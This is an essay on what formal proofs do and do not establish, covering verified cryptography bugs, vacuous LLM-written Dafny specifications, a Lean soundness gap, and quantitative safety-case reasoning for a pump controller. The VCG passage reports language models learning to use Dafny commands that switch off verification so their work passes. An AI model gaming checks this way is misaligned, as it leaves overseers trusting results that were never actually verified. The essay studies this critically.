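The security firm Symbolic Software then looked for more defects in Cryspen's libraries, and its *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) lists five. One involved a 32-bit counter that must never repeat a value, because a repeat can let an attacker read messages. In released software, the counter returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. In another, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of passing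 the error on.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* a week after the post first appeared. Bhargavan acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Bhargavan also described the record of an older library, HACL\*, which consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of supporting C code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Bugs in the supporting code were more common, although it makes up about 1.3% of the total.

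On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. The first was a rounding error. One step of ML-KEM takes a number x of d bits, calculates 3329 × x ÷ 2ᵈ and rounds the result. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then drop the fraction. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0.

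Symbolic Software wrote that the two formulas disagree on every input for each of the five values of d it listed. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0.

The second mistake was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a false lemma, an intermediate result in a proof, which stated that certain 12-bit values always fit into a single bit. Someone had probably copied it from the one-bit version.

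In the first two cases the program was right and the specification was wrong. The two gave different results, so no valid proof could have shown that they matched, and trying to finish the proofs would have exposed both mistakes. The critics were therefore wrong to argue that even complete proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition.

All three defects went undetected because the checker had not examined the relevant proofs. The build settings let it accept some modules without checking them, in one case because checking was slow, and the critics found no automatic process that switched on the full check. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed these modules as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification before the developers accept it. That statement and the critics' finding can both be true if the automatic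 check ran but skipped these modules.

Bhargavan's statement about the verified code is also still true if read literally, since none of the three mistakes made libcrux calculate anything wrongly. But assessors who had relied on the documentation and taken "this module meets its specification" as a certain premise would have had no proof of it. Assessors of a safety case should run the checker themselves with every shortcut turned off.

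By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. Symbolic Software sells security audits and Cryspen sells verified software, so both have a commercial interest in how customers see the dispute.

### Specifications that rule out too little

A proof can also succeed because the specification requires almost nothing of the program. Suppose the tank's specification requires the program to open the valve whenever the reading exceeds the limit, but the reading in the model can never exceed it. The program then satisfies the specification whatever it does. Specialists call such a result vacuous. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues in 2001 described an efficient way to detect vacuous results, and commercial tools now routinely check for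 them.

The problem has become more pressing now that language models write specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A postcondition in Dafny is a statement of what a piece of code must achieve, such as "the result is the largest number in the list". Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes a Dafny program that software then translates into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each problem in three sets of programming exercises ten times.

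| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier had checked, for instance, that these programs would stop, but not that their answers were right. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to the separate specification, and the remaining 1.9% had one that did. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a postcondition may be meaningful without referring to the specification, or refer to it and still be empty. The share of accepted programs with a useful postcondition could therefore be above or below 1.9%, but it is at most 5.3%.

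These figures show that a verifier's acceptance is a poor premise unless someone has also read the specification. They can't tell us how often AI-written specifications are empty in general, because the earlier method's prompt included an example without a postcondition, which the model probably copied.

In *VCG*, Vempaty and colleagues at Emergence AI describe how the language models in early versions of their VCG system learned to use Dafny commands that switch off parts of the verification. After blocking those commands, they found that about 27% of accepted components still had postconditions that did not refer to the specification. VCG now rejects these components too.

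Vempaty and colleagues ran hidden tests on programs in which every component had passed both the verifier and the new check. In one set of exercises, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) still failed, and in another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Some of these failures may come from the translation into the final programming language or from faulty tests, but a weak specification can easily cause one. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still satisfy a specification that requires only that the result not be negative.

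The other 1,316 programs in the second set passed their tests. Only 535 of them (41%) also passed a further group of checks, one of which runs the postcondition on wrong answers to see whether it rejects them. So most of the programs that gave the right answers had an inadequate specification or proof. An assessor might still have good reason to trust such a program, but only because of its tests.

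### Mistakes in proof checkers

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a “proof” of the theorem that is only a few lines long, whereas Anthropic's Lean version of the proof runs to 13 million lines.

The security firm Trail of Bits built a false proof of Fermat's theorem using a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asks for one byte at an impossibly distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. By using both versions in one proof, the firm could derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the theorem did too.

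This was a defect in the link between a definition and its compiled code. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, had no fault. The proof depended on the command native_decide, which accepts the result of running compiled code, so the compiler must be trusted too. Users can see this dependence by listing the axioms behind a theorem, and an assessor who cannot follow the proof can still ask for that list. The developers finished correcting the fault five days after hearing of it, but it had been present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

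The kernel that checks a proof can itself have bugs, and one defence is to check the proof again with a kernel written by other people. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. As with two shutdown channels, the second kernel helps less if both teams misunderstood the same thing.

A second kernel does not help when the theorem is true but is not the one the engineers wanted, because every correct kernel would approve the same proof. Lean first translates what a user writes into the simpler language of the kernel. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that a bug in this translation could not make the kernel accept a contradiction, but could lead it to approve a valid proof of a different statement.

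### Proofs about compiled code

Some proofs cover only the design. For example, Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of a blockchain rule. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025 and established that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees. Programmers could still have implemented the rule incorrectly, and a proof about the compiled program would expose that mistake.

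In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about 123 libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory fault or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, confirmed the proofs, and the whole project took a few weeks.

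The fuzz tests existed before the proofs, so Claude could not choose a specification that happened to be easy to prove. But the property is modest, because a library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing or failing an assertion would satisfy it.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that during the project Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. These bugs suggest that fuzzing misses many bugs. They do not count against verification, since nobody had verified the libraries before. Where Claude had to repair a library to complete the proof, the guarantee applies only to the repaired version.

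The proofs also depend on a model of the computer, in which a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Compiling the same library for another type of processor produces different instructions, which these proofs do not cover. Many computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof that covers a complete run of an x86 program under Linux.

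Reports disagree about the length of Anthropic's proofs. Keles says a billion lines, while OpenNET gives about 180 million in total and 600,000 per program. At 600,000 lines each, 239 programs would come to about 143 million, so the lower total seems more likely. The length of the part that people must trust is more useful to an assessor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, so reviewers can ignore 99.6% of the text. If they missed one mistake in every 10,000 lines of the specifications and rules, two or three would remain, and any of them could affect what the proofs establish.

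### Why these cases give no failure rate

Such reports cannot be used to work out how often verified software fails, because nobody knows how many verified programs they were drawn from. People publish when they find a defect, but rarely report on a verified program that has run for years without trouble. Programs advertised as verified may also attract more critics than ordinary ones.

The reports may also understate the share of defects that are in specifications, because those defects can take longer to find. A fuzzer can find a crash in a parser overnight, but the rounding error in the ML-KEM specification remained for a year and a half until someone read the formula. The good results for verified code are more informative, at least for CompCert and the distributed systems, because the testers looked for wrong behaviour as well as crashes.

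The experiments by Vempaty and colleagues are an exception, because they counted successes as well as failures. But their figures of 11.5% and 14.8% apply to short exercises with specifications that a language model wrote. They provide little evidence about software like HACL\*, whose specifications experts wrote and corrected over nine years.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose a group of verified programs before anyone looked for defects in them. For each program, they would record the exact property proved, the version, the assumptions, and the amount of use and testing. They would count every violation of a proved property, note where the defect was, and include programs with no violations in the total. Comparing these programs with a matched group of unverified ones would show how much difference the proofs made.

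Very high confidence would require following many programs. If researchers followed 200 similar programs and none violated a proved property, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such programs would violate one over the same period, assuming the programs were independent. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require nearly 3,000 programs with no violations.

AI could make such numbers possible. Anthropic's 239 programs already have a precise property and a stated input limit, so researchers could record over the coming years whether any input under 64 MB crashes one of them. But all 239 proofs rely on the same model of the processor and Linux, and one mistake in that model could invalidate many of them, so for this purpose the programs would count as far fewer than 239 independent ones.

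## How much doubt a proof removes from a whole safety case

Suppose a controller runs the pump that fills the tank. The top claim of its safety case is that it never issues a dangerous command in use, meaning a command to pump in more liquid when the pressure is already too high. The engineers have a machine-checked proof about a model of the controller and its surroundings, but they need four more premises to reach the top claim. All figures for this controller are illustrative.

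| Premise | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model satisfies the specification (proved). | 100% | 0% |
| The specification rules out every dangerous command. | 97% | 3% |
| The model covers the conditions the controller meets in use. | 95% | 5% |
| The proof tools and the runtime are sound. | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| The installed code is the code the engineers verified. | 99% | 1% |

If all five premises are true, the top claim must be true. The doubts add up to 9.5%, so the assessors should be at least 90.5% confident in it. The product rule gives about the same:

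1 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 90.8%

The chance that all five are true also can't exceed 95%, the figure for the weakest premise. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems with several parts, proves that both limits can occur. The assessors therefore can't narrow the range of 90.5% to 95% without knowing how the premises are related.

### Changing one premise at a time

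The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Sum of doubts | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Rate the proof at 99% instead of 100% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Replace the proof with tests that give 90% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| Halve the doubt about the model | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| Halve the doubt about the specification | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Halve the doubt about the installed code | 91.0% | 91.2% |
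| Halve the doubt about the tools and runtime | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Using the proof instead of the tests raises confidence in the whole case by nine or ten percentage points, but treating the proof as certain adds only about one. Assessors who object on principle to a confidence of 1 can use 99% and reach nearly the same total. Halving their doubt about the model would add more, about two and a half points.

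This comparison depends on how good the tests are. If tests could justify 99% confidence, the proof would add only one point, but even 90% is generous for tests of a claim that something never happens. The table also slightly understates the confidence that tests provide. Engineers can run them on the installed controller, which makes the last two premises unnecessary and raises the total with tests to 82% or 83%. The proof's advantage is then about eight points.

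If a safety case has 20 proofs that each deserve 99% confidence, treating them all as certain could hide up to 20 percentage points of doubt, compared with one point for a single proof.

Improving the proof cannot make up for doubt about the other premises. If a regulator wanted the doubts to add up to no more than 5%, which would guarantee 95% confidence, doubt about the model alone would reach that limit.

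### When the proof and the tests share a specification

A team can also keep the proof and add the tests as a second argument for the same top claim. According to Littlewood and Wright, the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55 suggested this combination of logical proof and statistical testing.

Suppose the tests alone would give 90% confidence in the top claim, leaving 10% doubt. The argument from the proof leaves 9.2% doubt by the product rule. If the two arguments failed independently, both would fail 0.9% of the time, and the assessors could be 99.1% confident.

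But suppose the specification lets the controller pump until the pressure reaches 8 bar, and the liquid is dangerous above 6 bar. The proof establishes that the controller stops at 8 bar. The testers take their expected results from the same specification, so they also mark stopping at 8 bar as correct. Both arguments then support the claim that a dangerous controller is safe, and neither reveals the mistake.

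The specification has a 3% chance of being wrong. If it is right, the doubt left by the other premises is about 6.4% for the proof and 7.2% for the tests. Treating only those remaining doubts as independent gives:

doubt after both = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.064 × 0.072 ≈ 3.4%

The assessors can therefore be about 96.6% confident, rather than the 99.1% they would calculate if they assumed independence. Their doubt is nearly four times as large, and more tests against the same specification can't reduce it below 3%.

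*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the general formula. If two arguments have doubts d₁ and d₂, then:

P(both fail) = d₁ × d₂ + covariance of the two failures

The covariance is positive when the arguments tend to fail together, and here it is about 2.5 percentage points. Assessors who assume independence leave it out, so they overestimate how useful the second argument is.

The effect can be much larger. In one of Littlewood and Wright's calculations, the specification has an 80% chance of being right, and verification is infallible if the specification is right. The program passes verification and 4,602 tests. With this same evidence, the doubt that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands would be 0.022% if a wrong specification never led to a wrong test oracle, and 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if it always did.

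Whether the proof is certain matters even less when the safety case also includes an argument from testing. Rating the proof at 99% instead of 100% lowers the combined confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the argument from testing would probably still hold if the proof were wrong.

### The risk if the argument is wrong

Confidence of 90.5% may be acceptable for a pump that can only spill water but far too low for one that can burst a tank of poison. Assessors can account for the consequences with Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, which weights the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong by the probability of each.

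Let the risk be the chance of an accident on one demand, meaning one occasion when the controller has to decide whether to pump. If the argument is right, the controller never causes an accident, so the first part of the formula is 0:

total risk = 0.905 × 0 + 0.095 × risk if wrong

The total risk is about one in 10,500 if a faulty controller causes an accident once in 1,000 demands, and 9.5% if it causes one on every demand. The total depends only on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how often the controller would cause an accident if it is.

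Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about global catastrophes. An expert who calculates a very low probability of disaster has calculated the probability only for the case where the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the calculation may be flawed, and if the chance of a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Of these, a proof checker mainly protects against mistakes in the calculation.

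Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this reasoning to new aircraft and other critical systems. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and are sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 even if that claim is wrong. The upper limit on the risk is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

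This limit is 10,000 times the claimed risk. If the engineers strengthened the claim to one failure in a trillion demands and the assessors were still 99% confident in it, the limit would hardly change.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a case where trusting numbers did harm. Engineers were seriously concerned about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

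The formula can also be split by premise, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. A wrong pressure limit could matter every day, but a gap in the model may matter only in unusual weather. The following table assumes a failure rate for each case.

| What is wrong | Doubt | Accidents per million demands if it is wrong | Contribution to the risk, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
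| Specification | 3% | 10,000 | 300 |
| Model | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Tools or runtime | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Installed code | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **about 316** |

The model is the most doubtful premise, but the specification accounts for about 95% of the risk. Halving the doubt about the model would reduce the total risk by less than 1%, while halving the doubt about the specification would reduce it by nearly half. A team that chose what to work on by confidence alone would therefore choose the wrong premise.

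These failure rates are much harder to estimate than the doubts, because they describe a system whose faults nobody has found yet. Bishop and his coauthors suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. They could use airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct dangerous flaws in aircraft that regulators have already approved.

### Backup claims

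The engineers may not be able to make their main argument much more certain, but they can limit the risk if it fails. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, proposes a weaker backup claim that would still hold if the main one were wrong. For example, engineers might claim that an aircraft has at most one accident in 10 million flights, and that even if this is wrong, other facts limit the rate to one in 10,000.

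Strigini points out that safety analyses often already contain the material for such claims. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right to. Treating a claim as certain therefore has another drawback, because the evidence that would matter most if the claim were wrong then appears to have no value.

The tank's backup could be a mechanical switch that cuts the pump's power at high pressure. Suppose the assessors are sure that, even if the main argument is wrong, the switch limits accidents to one in 10,000 demands. The total risk on the first demand is then at most 0.095 × 0.0001, or 9.5 in a million. Without the switch, they would have to assume that every demand causes an accident if the main argument is wrong, and the limit would be 9.5%.

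Safe operation also lowers the limit, as the table shows using conservative Bayesian inference.

| Demands without an accident | Highest risk on the next demand, no backup | Highest risk on the next demand, with backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95,000 in a million | 9.5 in a million |
| 1,000 | 37 in a million | 8.7 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3.7 in a million | 3.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 0.37 in a million | 0.37 in a million |

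The backup makes an enormous difference at first but none after about 10,000 safe demands, because by then the operating record supports an equally strong limit. Bishop and colleagues describe the same general pattern. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) add in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* that even a modest fallback claim can improve what engineers can say about early operation.

The assessors need high confidence in the backup too. If they are only 99% sure of it and can't limit the failure rate in the other 1% of cases, the initial risk rises from 9.5 to about 960 in a million. That is still about 100 times lower than with no backup. The 2024 paper suggests a chain of fallback claims, each weaker than the one before, to cover such cases.

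Confidence in a backup claim must also be judged on the assumption that the main claim is wrong. If the engineers set the switch using the pressure limit in the specification, the switch will fail in exactly the cases where the specification is faulty. The chance of that is 3%, so the initial risk could be as high as 3%, or about 3,000 times the risk with a reliable switch. The engineers should set the switch from separate data on the tank and its contents.

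A backup claim of this kind also does little to reduce the risk over a very long period. A faulty controller that causes one accident in 10,000 demands will almost certainly cause an accident within 100,000 demands. The chance that the controller ever causes an accident is therefore still as high as 9.5%, unless the operators find the fault first.

Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim and a weaker but more credible one. A developer with a backup can use both, each for the part of the risk it limits.

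### Comparing ways to reduce the remaining doubt

The engineers could monitor the model's assumptions, restrict the controller's use or have someone else review the specification, each of which addresses a different premise.

A monitor could measure the temperature and the inflow and stop the pump when either leaves the range the model covers. If it acts in time in 80% of the cases where the model does not fit, the doubt about the model falls from 5% to 1%. But a monitor can check only the assumptions that someone has thought of. If half of the 5% comes from conditions that nobody has listed, the doubt falls only to 3%.

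The operators might run the pump only indoors and with one liquid. This could reduce the doubt about the model to 2%, but it adds the premise that the operators will respect these limits. If the assessors have 1% doubt about that premise, doubt falls by a net two percentage points.

A restriction can help a great deal when it also reduces exposure to danger. For self-driving cars, Krook and colleagues assume one encounter with a pedestrian every 1,000 hours on a 50 km/h urban road and one every ten million hours on a 100 km/h highway. The same safety requirement therefore allows the car to hit someone at more than 40 km/h in at most one encounter in a million on the urban road, but in one in 100 on the highway. A developer could meet this requirement far more easily by limiting the car to highways, as long as pedestrians really are that rare there.

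A restriction can also be temporary. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing new systems gradually, as with a new aircraft type. The pump's operators could start with a few tanks to limit how many accidents can happen before anyone discovers a fault.

The next table assumes that an independent review halves the doubt about the specification, that the monitor reduces the doubt about the model to 1%, and that the narrower use has the effect described above. It also assumes that operators who break the limits cause accidents at the same rate as a gap in the model does.

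| Measure | Confidence from the proof alone (sum of doubts) | Confidence from the proof and the tests | Accidents per million demands, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 96.6% | 316 |
| Monitoring | 94.5% | 96.8% | 312 |
| Narrower use | 92.5% | 96.7% | 314 |
| Independent review | 92.0% | 98.0% | 166 |

When the team has only the proof, monitoring is the best measure and the review is the worst. The order reverses when the team also has tests, because tests can compensate for a gap in the model but not for a mistake in the specification they share with the proof. The review also reduces the risk of accidents far more than the other measures, but only because the example assumes that a wrong specification is especially dangerous.

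The review is worth this much only if the reviewers can find mistakes that the authors missed. Littlewood and Wright say that separate teams might provide some protection against people making the same mistakes. Reviewers who start from the authors' list of hazards are likely to miss any hazards it omits, so it would be better for them to write their own list first and then compare it with the specification.

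The testers can also reduce the shared doubt by working out the expected results from the properties of the tank and the liquid instead of from the specification. In the example with the wrong pressure limit, they would expect the pump to stop at 6 bar, and the first test above that pressure would fail. If such tests exposed half of the possible mistakes in the specification, the shared doubt would fall from 3% to 1.5%, as much as with the review.
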